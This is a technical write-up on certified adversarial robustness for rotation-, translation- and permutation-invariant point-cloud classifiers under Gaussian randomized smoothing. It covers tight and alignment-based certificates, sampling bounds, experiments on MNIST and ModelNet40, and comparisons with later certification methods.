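The same criterion applies to any number of points. A flat classifier is invariant to the order of the rows only if the perturbation moves every point by the same vector. For every other aligned perturbation, the tight bound on p' is strictly higher than the orbit-based one. As with the sign flip, the improvement should be small when the points are many multiples of σ apart, because a single pairing dominates the permanent. It could be larger for dense clouds, where neighbouring points are less than σ apart and many pairings contribute.

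## Rotations, where alignment is not the best possible

For rotations, the tight certificate covers more than the tube around the orbit of X. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove this in their fifth theorem. Let g be invariant to rotations about the origin in two or more dimensions, let p lie strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose that X' is not a rotated copy of X. Then, for every rotation matrix R,

min Pr[h(X' + E) = y*] > Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ||X'Rᵀ − X||/σ ),

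where the minimum runs over all rotation-invariant classifiers h that return y* with probability at least p at X. The right-hand side is the bound that the orbit-based certificate uses after aligning X' with R. Even the best alignment therefore underestimates how often g must return y* at X'.

### Why a flat boundary cannot be rotation-invariant

Rotating X' does not change how often an invariant classifier returns y* on noisy copies of the input, so the left-hand side is also the minimum over invariant classifiers at X'Rᵀ. The right-hand side is the minimum over all classifiers at X'Rᵀ. As in the sign-flip example, the two can be equal only if the flat classifier is invariant. Here the flat classifier returns y* where ⟨Z, W⟩ ≤ c, for W = X'Rᵀ − X and some threshold c.

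The flat classifier is not invariant under all rotations. If it were invariant under a rotation matrix Q, it would return y* at Z exactly when it does at ZQᵀ. Since ⟨ZQᵀ, W⟩ = ⟨Z, WQ⟩, the half-spaces with normals W and WQ would coincide, so WQ would equal W. But W is not zero, because X' is not a rotated copy of X. In every even dimension, reversing all coordinates is a rotation (a half turn in the plane), and it gives WQ = −W, which differs from W. In three dimensions, a half turn about one coordinate axis reverses the other two columns of W, which changes W for at least one choice of axis. Other odd dimensions work the same way.

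With a smaller group, alignment can still be optimal for some perturbations. For example, a classifier for scans of cars may be invariant only to rotations about the vertical axis. If the attacker only raises or lowers points, every row of W is vertical, so WQ = W for every Q in the group. The flat classifier is then invariant, and alignment gives the tight bound. If any horizontal movement remains after alignment, the tight bound is strictly better than the one from alignment.

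On the surface of the tube, the orbit-based bound equals 1/2, so by the theorem the tight bound exceeds 1/2 there. The tight bound varies continuously with X', so the certified region extends past the tube at every point of its surface. The theorem does not quantify how far.

### The certificate in the plane

In two dimensions the worst-case classifier has an explicit formula. It compares the orbit-averaged densities of X and X', which for rotations means averaging exp(⟨ZR(ω)ᵀ, X⟩/σ²) over all angles ω. For any cloud A, let A⊥ be A after a quarter turn clockwise, and let a = ⟨Z, X⟩ and b = ⟨Z, X⊥⟩. Then

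⟨ZR(ω)ᵀ, X⟩ = a cos ω + b sin ω = r cos(ω − ω₀), with r = √(a² + b²).

Here r is the largest inner product between X and any rotation of Z. Alignment uses only this largest value, while the tight certificate averages over all angles. The average is I₀(r/σ²), where I₀ is the modified Bessel function of order zero, and I₀(x) is the average of exp(x cos ω) over a full turn. I₀(x) equals 1 at x = 0 and grows with x.

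Define a', b' and r' in the same way, with X' in place of X. The worst-case rotation-invariant classifier returns y* where

I₀(r'/σ²) / I₀(r/σ²) ≤ κ.

A noisy cloud has 2N random coordinates, but this ratio depends only on a, b, a' and b'. All four are linear in Z, so they are jointly Gaussian. Theorem 6 of the 2022 paper gives their means and covariances in terms of ||X||, ||Δ|| and the inner products ε₁ = ⟨X, Δ⟩ and ε₂ = ⟨X⊥, Δ⟩.

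The means are easy to recompute from X' = X + Δ and two facts about quarter turns. A cloud is at right angles to its own quarter turn, so ⟨A, A⊥⟩ = 0, and exchanging two clouds reverses the sign, so ⟨A, B⊥⟩ = −⟨B, A⊥⟩. For noisy copies of X, the average of Z is X, and the means are

- a: ⟨X, X⟩ = ||X||²
- b: ⟨X, X⊥⟩ = 0
- a': ⟨X, X'⟩ = ||X||² + ε₁
- b': ⟨X, X'⊥⟩ = ⟨X, Δ⊥⟩ = −ε₂

For noisy copies of X', the average of Z is X', and the means are

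- a: ⟨X', X⟩ = ||X||² + ε₁
- b: ⟨X', X⊥⟩ = ε₂
- a': ⟨X', X'⟩ = ||X||² + 2ε₁ + ||Δ||²
- b': ⟨X', X'⊥⟩ = 0

All eight values agree with Theorem 6, which lists a' and b' first and divides everything by σ². The covariance of any two of the numbers is σ² times the inner product of the clouds that define them. For example, a and a' have covariance σ²(||X||² + ε₁), and a and b are independent.

Suppose again that the attacker rotates the three-point cloud by a quarter turn and pushes the second point outwards by 0.1. Then ||X||² = 5, ||Δ||² = 10.41, ε₁ = −5 and ε₂ = −5.2.

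| Number | Mean for noisy copies of X | Mean for noisy copies of X' |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 |
| b | 0 | −5.2 |
| a' | 0 | 5.41 |
| b' | 5.2 | 0 |

Without noise, r' = 5.2 at X. This is the sum of the two singular values, 4.2 and 1, that gave the best rotation for the same pair of clouds.

Dividing all lengths by σ leaves the certificate unchanged, so four numbers describe the problem: ||X||/σ, ||Δ||/σ, and the two inner products divided by ||X||·||Δ||. The two scaled inner products give the direction of Δ relative to the cloud and form a point in the unit disc. At (1, 0) the attacker enlarges the cloud, and at (−1, 0) the attacker shrinks it. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are the directions in which the cloud starts to move when it turns clockwise or anticlockwise. At (0, 0) the attacker changes the cloud's shape, and Δ has no component along enlargement or rotation. The number of points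 in the cloud matters only through its effect on ||X||.

### A cloud much smaller than the noise

The gain is largest when X is tiny compared with σ. In the limit X = 0, both a and b are zero, so the denominator I₀(r/σ²) is 1 and the worst-case classifier returns y* when r' is below a threshold. For noisy copies of X, (r'/(σ||Δ||))² is the sum of the squares of two independent standard normal variables, so it has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and is below t with probability 1 − exp(−t/2). Setting this probability to p = 0.8 gives the threshold t = −2 ln 0.2 = 3.22.

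For noisy copies of X', one of the two normal variables has mean ||Δ||/σ instead of zero. The probability that the sum of their squares stays below 3.22 falls as ||Δ|| grows, reaching 1/2 at ||Δ|| = 1.46σ. For σ = 0.5, the tight radius is 0.73, whereas alignment gives 0.42. Certifying a perturbation of size σ requires p above 0.66 with the tight certificate and above 0.84 with alignment.

The same calculation works for a cloud of any size if the attacker only enlarges or shrinks it. X' is then a multiple of X, so r' is the same multiple of r. The Bessel ratio rises with r if the attacker enlarges the cloud and falls with r if the attacker shrinks it. In both cases the boundary of the worst-case classifier is a circle around the origin in the plane that X and X⊥ span. For p = 0.8, the certified norms of X' are as follows.

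| Norm of X | Certified by alignment | Certified by the tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.84σ | 0 to 1.46σ |
| σ | 0.16σ to 1.84σ | 0 to 1.95σ |
| 2σ | 1.16σ to 2.84σ | 0.99σ to 2.88σ |
| 4.47σ | 3.63σ to 5.31σ | 3.61σ to 5.32σ |

For a single point in the plane, this table gives the whole certificate, because every other point is a rotated and scaled copy of the clean one. When the point lies at distance σ from the origin, the tight region is a full disc of radius 1.95σ, and the alignment region is a ring with a small hole. The last row is for the three-point cloud with σ = 0.5. The tight certificate covers enlargements of up to 19.0%, and the alignment certificate covers up to 18.8%.

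Gains are large only when the noise almost completely hides the cloud. A smoothed classifier then receives nearly the same noise for every small cloud and has to give most of them the same class, so the classifiers with the strongest certificates are of little use.

### Why the gain fades for a large cloud

Most of the pattern in the table comes from the geometry of the circle. Noise reaches only a few σ from the centre of the distribution, and a circle whose radius is many σ is nearly straight over that distance, so the boundary of the worst-case classifier is almost the flat one assumed under alignment.

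For perturbations in other directions, the explanation lies in the shape of I₀. The expansion for large x in RDocumentation's *besselIasym*, a manual page for the R language, gives

log I₀(x) ≈ x − ½ ln(2πx),

with further terms that shrink like 1/x. Near zero, log I₀(x) is about x²/4, but for large x it is almost a straight line. For the three-point cloud with σ = 0.5, the relevant x is near ||X||²/σ² = 20, where log I₀ rises by 0.975 per unit of x. The logarithm of the Bessel ratio is therefore close to (r' − r)/σ², the difference between two aligned inner products.

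When ||X|| is many times σ, the orientation of a noisy copy can be estimated accurately. The error in its best angle is about σ/||X|| radians, which is 13 degrees for the three-point cloud and about half a degree when ||X|| = 100σ. Nearly the same rotation then best matches the copy to both X and the aligned X', so r' − r is close to ⟨Z, X'⟩ − ⟨Z, X⟩ = ⟨Z, Δ⟩, where Δ is the perturbation left after alignment. Thresholding ⟨Z, Δ⟩ gives a flat classifier. The invariance constraint still excludes this exact classifier, but an invariant one can approximate it by rotating each noisy copy to match X before applying the threshold.

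Real point clouds tend to fall in this regime because ||X|| grows with the square root of the number of points. If 1,024 points lie at a root-mean-square distance of 0.5 from the centre, ||X|| is 16, which is 64σ when σ = 0.25. For perturbations that enlarge the cloud, the tight radius then exceeds the alignment radius by only about 0.00005σ. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore regard alignment as a good approximation in practice.

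Once ||X|| exceeds about 27σ, I₀(||X||²/σ²) overflows double precision, so a program has to work with log I₀.

### The same contrast in multi-reference alignment

Multi-reference alignment is the problem of reconstructing a signal from many noisy copies, each transformed in an unknown way. It is a simple model of cryo-electron microscopy, where each image shows a molecule in an unknown orientation. Since the copies fit any transformed version of the signal equally well, the aim is to recover the signal's orbit, the set of all such versions.

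The difficulty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which Abbe, Bendory and colleagues define as the signal energy divided by the noise variance (*Multireference Alignment is Easier with an Aperiodic Translation Distribution*, 2017). For a point cloud this is (||X||/σ)². For cyclic shifts, Perry, Weed and colleagues proved that the number of copies needed grows as the inverse of this ratio when it is high and as the inverse cube when it is low (*The sample complexity of multi-reference alignment*, 2017). Halving the size of the signal therefore takes 4 times as many copies in the first case and 64 times as many in the second.

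Rotations in space behave similarly at high noise. *Orbit recovery for spherical functions* (2025) considers functions on several concentric shells. With three or more shells, the number of copies must grow faster than σ⁶ to recover the orbit. The exponent is twice the order of the lowest moment that determines the orbit, which here is the third, an average of products of three values. The first moment, a plain average of the copies, would need only σ², but averaging over unknown rotations removes too much of the signal to identify the orbit.

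The worst-case invariant classifier has a related limitation. It is built from the exact X and X', but it must identify which orbit a noisy copy came from without using the copy's orientation. When both clouds are small, the difference appears only in second-order terms, because log I₀(x) ≈ x²/4 for small x. The same effect makes molecules hard to reconstruct, but here it strengthens the certificate. For X = 0 and p = 0.8, a perturbation of 0.1σ lowers the black-box bound on p' by 0.029 and the tight bound by only 0.0016.

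For long signals, the change between the two regimes can be sharp. *Multi-Reference Alignment in High Dimensions* (Romanov, Bendory and Ordentlich, 2020) shows this for cyclic shifts of signals of length L. Not knowing the shifts only slightly increases the number of copies needed when L/(σ² log L) is above 2, but at 2 or below that number grows much faster with the noise. This threshold and the exponents do not apply to certificates, because these papers estimate an unknown signal from many copies, while a certificate compares two known clouds through one noisy copy at a time. In both problems, an unknown rotation matters little once it can be determined from the noisy copy.

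### Rotations in space, with and without shifts

In three dimensions the average runs over three angles, one for each coordinate axis. The integrand needs a factor cos(ω₂), where ω₂ is the angle about the y-axis and runs from −90 to 90 degrees. Without this factor the average would count rotations near both ends of that range too heavily, just as a flat map of the Earth gives too much area to the poles. Integrating over the angle about the z-axis produces I₀ again. Schuchardt and Günnemann know of no closed formula for the integral over the other two angles, so they evaluate it numerically.

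The integral depends on Z only through the 3 × 3 matrix XᵀZ. Multiplying this matrix by a rotation on either side does not change the average over all rotations, so the integral depends only on the matrix's three singular values and the sign of its determinant, the same quantities that determine the best alignment. A program could therefore tabulate the integral in advance as a function of three numbers.

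The worst-case classifier needs XᵀZ and X'ᵀZ, which together have 18 entries. Schuchardt and Günnemann say that sampling from a 16-dimensional Gaussian is enough. Their construction sets one entry of each matrix to zero, namely the inner product of the cloud's second column with the noisy copy's first column. That entry is random for any cloud with depth in all three directions, and it appears in their own formula for the integral. Dropping it gives a different classifier from the worst one, and the resulting bound has no guarantee. Their proof for rotations and translations together correctly uses all 18 entries, and sampling the two extra numbers takes almost no computation.

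The gain for tiny clouds is somewhat larger in three dimensions than in the plane. For a single point at the origin with p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier thresholds the noisy copy's distance from the origin. The tight radius is then 1.59σ in three dimensions, compared with 1.46σ in the plane and 1.27σ on a line, where the symmetry is a sign flip.

If g is also invariant to translations, centring X and X' first reduces the problem to rotations alone (Theorem 7). The paper's integrand again lacks the term that keeps the integral over shifts finite, but the conclusion holds. The noisy copies don't need to be centred, because the rows of the centred cloud X̃ sum to zero, so shifting Z doesn't change its inner product with X̃.

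Centring also lowers the norm that controls the gain. For the three-point cloud, ||X|| = 2.24 and ||X̃|| = 1.83, so with σ = 0.5 the norm-to-noise ratio falls from 4.47 to 3.65. The effect is greater for a small cloud far from the origin. A certificate for rotations about the origin gains almost nothing for such a cloud because ||X|| is large, but with translation invariance the relevant norm depends only on the cloud's size.

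### Computing the bound by sampling

For translations, the tight bound can be computed from a formula. For rotations, finding κ and then p' requires probabilities under a Gaussian in 4 or 18 dimensions, which Schuchardt and Günnemann estimate by sampling. Their procedure combines three confidence bounds.

1. Bound p from below. Compute the usual Clopper–Pearson bound at level α from N₁ noisy copies of X.
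2. Bound κ from below. Draw N₂ samples of the four (or 18) numbers for noisy copies of X, compute the density ratio for each and sort the results. The true κ is the value that the ratio stays below with probability p. Take the largest ratio in the sorted list that lies at or below κ with an error probability under α/2, according to a binomial test that uses the bound on p from step 1.
3. Bound p' from below. Draw N₃ samples of the same numbers for noisy copies of X', count how many have a ratio of at most κ, and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at level α/3. If it exceeds 1/2, the prediction at X' is certified.

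Each estimate errs in the safe direction, because a smaller p gives a smaller κ and a smaller κ gives a smaller p'. Only step 1 runs the network. The other two steps draw a few Gaussian numbers per sample, so millions of samples are practical in the plane, but in space each sample also needs two double integrals.

Suppose X = 0 and σ = 0.5, and the network classifies 80% of 10,000 noisy copies as y*. At α = 0.001, the bound on p is 0.787. With 10,000 samples in step 2, the program takes about the 7,735th ratio in the sorted list instead of the 7,870th. With 10,000 samples in step 3 as well, it certifies perturbations of size up to about 0.66. Using a million samples in each of the last two steps raises this to 0.70. The orbit-based radius from the same 10,000 network runs is 0.40.

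For larger clouds, sampling error can reduce the radius by more than the tight certificate increases it. At p = 0.8, using n samples in each of steps 2 and 3 reduces the radius by about 9σ/√n in total, which is 0.09σ for n = 10,000. The three-point cloud's tight radius against enlargement is only 0.01σ larger than its alignment radius, so n must be about a million to match the alignment radius. A sensible approach is to compute both certificates and accept X' if either covers it. This adds no new source of error because both use the same bound on p.

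The error levels need a correction. Schuchardt and Günnemann choose α, α/2 and α/3 by reference to the Holm–Bonferroni method, and say that all three bounds then hold together with probability 1 − α. Holm's method, however, assigns its levels to hypotheses in the order of their observed p-values, with the strictest level for the smallest. Here the levels are fixed beforehand and a valid certificate relies on all three bounds at once. The failure probabilities can add up to

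α + α/2 + α/3 = 1.83α,

so α = 0.001 guarantees 99.82% and not 99.9%. The true rate of false certificates is probably lower, since a bound that fails slightly can be offset by slack in the other two, but that is no proof. Using α/3 for each bound restores the stated guarantee, by simple addition. It costs little: in the example, the bound on p falls from 0.787 to 0.786.

The guarantee also applies to only one X' at a time. Testing another perturbed input can reuse step 1, but steps 2 and 3 depend on X' and need new samples, with a new chance of error each time. The orbit-based certificate avoids this limit because it needs only the bound on p.

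A program can also use the runner-up class, as the sharper Gaussian radius does, by computing an upper bound on the runner-up's probability at X'. The maximizing classifier returns the runner-up where the density ratio is at least κ, with κ now set by the runner-up's probability at X. Step 2 must still bound κ from below, because a smaller threshold enlarges the region and makes the upper bound more conservative. Using the runner-up doubles the number of confidence bounds to six, so the simple correction would give each one α/6.

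## Experiments on point clouds

Schuchardt and Günnemann use numerical sweeps, without a neural network, to compare how much each certificate can prove for a given cloud size, noise level and perturbation. They then measure how often the certificates succeed for trained networks, where p has to be estimated from samples.

### Data and settings

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-drawn models of objects such as bottles and vases, in 40 classes, with 2,468 of them in the test set. Schuchardt and Günnemann treated the handwritten digits of MNIST as planar clouds. Every cloud in both datasets has 1,024 points. Rotating a 6 by a half turn gives a 9, so a rotation-invariant classifier cannot distinguish them, and the two digits share one class.

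Each confidence bound uses 10,000 samples. The paper's main text gives the allowed failure probability α as 0.001, but an appendix gives 0.01. The choice hardly affects the radii. If all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the largest certified radius is 3.20σ for α = 0.001 and 3.31σ for α = 0.01. However, the larger α allows ten times as many false certificates. The calculations below use α = 0.001.

### The smallest p that still certifies

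In the sweeps, Schuchardt and Günnemann computed the smallest p at which each certificate still covers a given perturbation. A smaller value means a stronger certificate, because the certificate then applies to classifiers with less consistent predictions. For the black-box certificate, this value is Φ(||Δ||/σ), so covering a perturbation of size σ in any direction requires p above 0.84.

When ||X|| is many times σ, the tight certificate improves on this only for perturbations close to pure rotations. The geometry of alignment explains why. Let

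s = ⟨X⊥, Δ⟩ / (||X||·||Δ||),

which measures how much of Δ turns the cloud, with X⊥ again standing for X after a quarter turn. For a planar cloud much larger than the perturbation, the best rotation removes the turning component and leaves

d(X, X') ≈ ||Δ||·√(1 − s²).

For ||Δ|| = σ this gives the following values. The tight certificate needs almost the same p as alignment does when the cloud is this large.

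| Turning component s | Alignment distance | Smallest p with alignment | Smallest p without invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.87σ | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.44σ | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.14σ | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

When a perturbation's rotational component is half its total length (s = 0.5), the required p falls by only 0.03. Random noise on 1,024 planar points has 2,048 coordinates, so its s is typically about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02, and invariance has almost no effect on the required p. Invariance therefore helps almost exclusively against attacks that include a deliberate rotation.

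### Noise followed by a rotation

The main experiment with trained networks adds a random perturbation of size ||Δ|| = 0.1 to a cloud and also rotates the cloud, with smoothing noise of σ = 0.1. The share of clouds that the black-box certificate covers falls to about zero at a rotation of only 2°. The shares for the orbit-based and tight certificates stay nearly flat as the angle grows.

The size of the clouds explains the collapse. An average MNIST cloud has norm 10.67, and rotating it by an angle θ moves it by 2 × 10.67 × sin(θ/2). At 2° this is 0.37, which is more than the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify, 0.32, even if every copy gets the same class. The random perturbation is nearly at right angles to this movement, so it increases the total distance only slightly.

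| Rotation | Distance from the turn alone | Total distance from X | Copies needed without invariance, if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.10 | 40 |
| 1° | 0.19 | 0.21 | 400 |
| 2° | 0.37 | 0.39 | 120,000 |
| 5° | 0.93 | 0.94 | more than 10²¹ |

With 10,000 copies, the black-box certificate can cover the average digit up to about 1.6°. More sampling would raise this limit slightly, but no feasible amount would raise it to 5°. The choice between the two values of α makes little difference here either, since α = 0.01 raises the limit only to 1.7°.

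Alignment removes the rotation, so the orbit-based certificate needs the same p at every angle. The bound on p must exceed Φ(1) = 0.841, which requires about 85% of the 10,000 copies to agree. In principle, the orbit-based rate is therefore also the same at every angle, and any variation comes from the random draws.

The tight certificate did not cover any sample that the orbit-based one missed. At 107σ, the clouds are far too large for its theoretical advantage to show. Its extra sampling, with 10,000 samples for each of its two additional bounds, also raises the bound on p it needs for this perturbation from 0.841 to about 0.863. The orbit-based method certifies a cloud whose bound falls between these values, but the tight one does not.

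### Scaling, and what translation invariance adds

An attacker can also enlarge or shrink the cloud. Rotation invariance does not help much against this, because a scaled copy is already aligned with the original. With σ = 0.2, Schuchardt and Günnemann found that adding translation invariance raised the largest perturbation that could be certified from about 0.62 to about 0.8.

This gain is possible only if the clouds are off-centre. Scaling a cloud by a factor c gives Δ = (c − 1)X, which moves the average point unless it is at the origin. With translation invariance, the certificate depends only on the change in size, not on the movement of the average. The two limits suggest that centring removes about a fifth of the perturbation's norm.

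The lower limit of 0.62 is close to the sampling cap of 0.64 for σ = 0.2. To reach 0.8, a black-box certificate would need about 220,000 agreeing copies, 22 times as many as were sampled here. Translation invariance therefore saves a lot of computation, because subtracting an average takes almost none.

### Running time

Computing one tight certificate took 0.05 seconds in two dimensions and 6.3 seconds in three, because of the numerical integration. Testing one perturbed version of each of the 2,468 ModelNet40 test clouds would therefore take about 4.3 hours, about four times as long as smoothing EnsPointNet. Each further perturbation would add another 4.3 hours. Alignment by rotation needs only the singular value decomposition of a 3 × 3 matrix.

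### Limits of the design

The experiments use random perturbations, not adversarially optimised ones. This doesn't affect the orbit-based certificate's guarantee, but the tight certificate depends on the direction of Δ. Random directions rarely point toward a rotation or a change of size, so the measured rates describe typical noise, not the worst perturbation of the same norm. On clouds this large, though, an optimised direction is unlikely to reveal much advantage for the tight method.

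Testing with random perturbations also gives little information about how conservative the certificates are. Measuring this would require attacking the smoothed classifier to find the distance at which its predictions change.

Both datasets are small and clean. MNIST digits are simple shapes, and ModelNet40 models come from design software and lack the gaps and clutter of real scans. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, measured how much a network's representation of a cloud changes when the noise grows from σ = 0.005 to σ = 0.05. For DGCNN, the average drop in cosine similarity was 0.105 on ModelNet40, 0.367 on a set of scanned indoor objects and 0.583 on scans of buildings. They trained on fewer clouds in the scanned sets, which may account for part of the difference. Still, a network that reacts this strongly to noise will probably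 have a lower p on real scans, and so smaller certified radii.

The smoothing noise, which lowers accuracy, is also large compared with these clouds. In an average MNIST cloud, the points have a root-mean-square distance of 0.33 from the origin, and smoothing with σ = 0.1 moves each one by about 0.14. The noise matrix has a norm of about 4.5, 45 times the size of the perturbation it protects against.

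### Do invariant networks cope with noise?

Every certificate here depends on p, so an invariant architecture that handles noise badly could lose more from a low p than it gains from its symmetry. Chowdhury and colleagues computed no certificates, but their benchmark measures accuracy on noisy clouds, which is a rough guide to the average p. They trained ten architectures on ten ModelNet40 classes, with 1,024 points per cloud, and tested them on 300 clouds. They also retrained each architecture with rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies of the clouds, adding a loss term that favors similar representations for all copies.

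| Network | Rotation invariance | Accuracy at σ = 0.05, first training | Accuracy at σ = 0.05, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | None | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| DGCNN | None | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| PointMLP | None | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| RIConv | Built in | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| RIConv++ | Built in | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| RISurConv | Built in | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| VN-PointNet | Built in | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| VN-DGCNN | Built in | 0.70 | 0.72 |

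After the first training, most of the invariant networks do much worse than the ordinary ones. Retraining nearly closes the gap for RIConv and RIConv++, which end within three points of the best network. RISurConv failed to train properly under this schedule, although its accuracy on clean clouds recovered when the loss was phased in. A control run showed that the gains came from the added copies, not the loss term. The last column is more relevant because base classifiers for smoothing normally train on noisy inputs. The noise level is only half that of the 2022 experiment with rotated clouds, so the comparison could differ at σ = 0.1.

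EnsPointNet and EnsDGCNN align clouds to their principal axes. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this alignment separately by applying it to networks that were already trained. At σ = 0.05, it lowered the average accuracy of five ordinary networks from 0.683 to 0.527. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the drop to the sensitivity of the axes to noise, but their results do not clearly support this, because alignment also lowered accuracy on clean clouds, from 0.913 to 0.737. Noise reduced accuracy by 0.23 without alignment and by 0.21 with it. Most of the loss from alignment seems to come from poses that the networks had never seen in training. The 2022 models trained in these poses, so their loss should be much smaller.

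A certificate also requires invariance on each noisy copy, not just on average. When Chowdhury and colleagues rotated the test clouds through 144 combinations of axis and angle, the accuracy of the two VN networks never changed. The accuracy of RIConv++ varied between 0.907 and 0.947, so its answers changed on at least 12 of the 300 clouds. If random steps inside the network caused these changes, they may not matter for smoothing, but if the rotations caused them, the orbit-based certificate does not apply exactly.

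### Point cloud certificates since 2022

No one seems to have independently replicated the 2022 experiments. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the 2022 paper among the uses of smoothing for point clouds but reports no new tests of it. Most other point cloud certificates address different threats, so their numbers cannot be ranked against those above.

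Some attackers change a few points without any limit on distance. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021) noted that randomized smoothing covers only modified points, and proposed PointGuard, which also covers added and deleted ones. *PointCert* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40 when an attacker may change up to 50 points arbitrarily. Neither smoothing nor PointGuard certifies any predictions in that setting. Smoothing fails there because a radius of 0.32 covers shifts of only 0.045 per point when 50 points move equally. PointCert gives no guarantee against an attacker who moves all 1,024 points slightly.

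*3DeformRS* (2022) certifies ordinary networks against another threat, small rotations. For a plain PointNet and rotations of 3° about the vertical axis, it obtained a certificate three times larger than that of earlier work and ran twenty times faster.

FreqCert, introduced in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025), is the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 setting. Like the Gaussian certificate, it limits the total norm of the perturbation, but it adds no noise. It connects each point to its nearest neighbours and computes the eigenvectors of the resulting graph, which act like waves of increasing frequency on the cloud. It assigns each point to the frequency at which the point responds most strongly. It then draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, one for each frequency band, classifies every group and takes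 a majority vote. The certified radius depends on how far the points are from switching to another frequency.

On ModelNet40, FreqCert certified some clouds up to a radius of 0.12, while the smoothing baseline certified none beyond 0.02. The baseline used σ = 0.5, where a radius of 0.02 corresponds to p = 0.516 and p = 0.6 would already give 0.127. The base classifier therefore hardly ever gave one class a clear majority among the noisy copies of a cloud. This is unsurprising, because noise at that level moves each point by about 0.87 in a cloud of radius 1. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 can certify radii up to 0.32 with 10,000 copies, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods at that noise level.

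Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing does not suit point clouds, because noise changes which points are neighbours. This can lower p, but the Gaussian certificate remains valid. They also describe FreqCert as, to their knowledge, the first certificate for point clouds under continuous perturbations of this kind, although the 2022 certificates already covered such perturbations.

The FreqCert guarantee has a gap as stated. Its radius formula does not depend on the network, or even on how many of the 32 groups voted for y*. It allows up to 15 groups to change their vote, which is guaranteed to preserve the majority only if all 32 agreed at the start. The proof idea limits changes in which points belong to a group, but an attacker can also move the points inside it. For example, shifting the whole cloud preserves all distances between points, and therefore the groups, but a base classifier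 that reacts to position could change its answer on every group. The theorem needs the further assumption that the base classifier ignores small movements, which PointNet does not automatically satisfy.

FreqCert kept an accuracy above 70% under gradient-based attacks with a perturbation size of 1.0, more than eight times its largest certified radius. However, such attacks give only an upper limit on robustness.

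FreqCert does not use invariance to enlarge its certified region, even though its grouping step depends only on distances between points and is therefore largely unaffected by rotations and shifts. PointCert and 3DeformRS do not use rotation symmetry for this purpose either. The clearest continuation is the 2023 work by Schuchardt and colleagues, which extends the idea from invariant classifiers to tasks where the output must change with the input, such as predicting the forces on a molecule's atoms, which should rotate when the molecule does. They define robustness by undoing the transformation in the output before comparing two predictions. This definition reduces to the alignment certificate when the output is a class label.

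## A symmetry transformation and bounded noise as one threat

An attacker who controls a point cloud can rotate it, shift it or reorder its points, and can also move individual points by small amounts. Under the joint threat model, the attacker can combine any transformation t in the group T with any perturbation Δ with ||Δ|| < r.

### The order of the two steps

An attacker who adds noise and then transforms the input produces t∘(X + Δ), while one who transforms first produces t∘X + Δ. The first attacker can reach every transformed copy of every point in the ball around X, which is exactly the orbit-based region. If the transformations preserve distances, the second attacker can reach the same set.

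To see this, let X' = t∘X + Δ. Since t⁻¹ preserves distances,

||t⁻¹∘X' − X|| = ||X' − t∘X|| = ||Δ|| < r.

So Δ' = t⁻¹∘X' − X is also an allowed perturbation, and X' = t∘(X + Δ'). Conversely, if X' = t∘(X + Δ), then X' lies at distance ||Δ|| from t∘X, so an attacker who transforms X first and then perturbs it can also reach X'. The orbit-based certificate with radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p) protects against attackers who apply the two steps in either order.

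The perturbation that produces a given result changes with the order of the noise and the transformation. In the planar cloud with points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), for example, a counterclockwise quarter turn and a push of 0.1 move the second point to (0, 2.1) whether the push is (0.1, 0) before the turn or (0, 0.1) after it. Alternating several times doesn't help the attacker either, because a transformation leaves the distance to the orbit of X unchanged and each round of noise increases it by at most the norm of that noise. Many small rounds therefore reach no further from the orbit than one round with the same total norm.

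When the symmetry is rescaling, the order of transformation and noise matters. Suppose the input is the point (1, 0) in the plane, and the attacker can multiply by any c > 0 and add noise of Euclidean norm at most r = 0.42. If the noise comes first, scaling stretches it too, and the attacker can reach a wedge of directions within about 25 degrees of the positive horizontal axis. If scaling comes first, the attacker can reach the strip of points within 0.42 of that axis. The point (10, 2) lies only in the wedge, and (0.1, 0.3) lies only in the strip. An orbit-based certificate for a scale-invariant classifier covers the wedge, so an attacker who shrinks the point and then adds noise can leave the certified region.

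Schuchardt and colleagues consider a different distance for such groups, which transforms both inputs before comparing them. They point out that it can fall below the alignment distance and so distort the original distance more than necessary. It is useless for rescaling, because shrinking any two clouds towards the origin brings them arbitrarily close together.

### Outputs that should change with the input

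A class label should stay the same when a molecule turns, but the forces on its atoms should turn with it. A function f is equivariant if f(t∘X) = t∘f(X) for every t and X, and invariance is the special case where t leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a model predicts a force of (1, 0, 0) on an atom, and (0, 1, 0) after a quarter turn of the molecule. The two vectors differ by 1.41, but both predictions can be correct because the force turned with the molecule.

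The 2023 framework of Schuchardt and colleagues removes this problem by turning the second output back before the comparison. Let d_in and d_out be ordinary distances between inputs and between outputs. For a task that is equivariant under T, the prediction f(X) is robust with tolerances ε and δ if

d_out( f(X), t⁻¹∘f(t∘X') ) ≤ δ

for every t in T and every X' with d_in(X, X') ≤ ε. With class labels and δ = 0, the condition is that f returns y* on everything the joint attacker can reach. With ε = 0, δ bounds the model's equivariance error. If T contains only the identity, the definition becomes ordinary robustness.

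The definition undoes only the transformation that the attacker applied. If it instead aligned the outputs and kept the smallest distance, as for the inputs, a model that rotated its forces by a random angle at every call would count as perfectly robust, because alignment would undo the error.

For the inputs, Schuchardt and colleagues derive the alignment distance from three requirements. The distance must not change when a group element acts on X', it must never exceed d_in, and it must be the largest function with these two properties. Any function with the first two satisfies

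d(X, X') = d(X, t∘X') ≤ d_in(X, t∘X')

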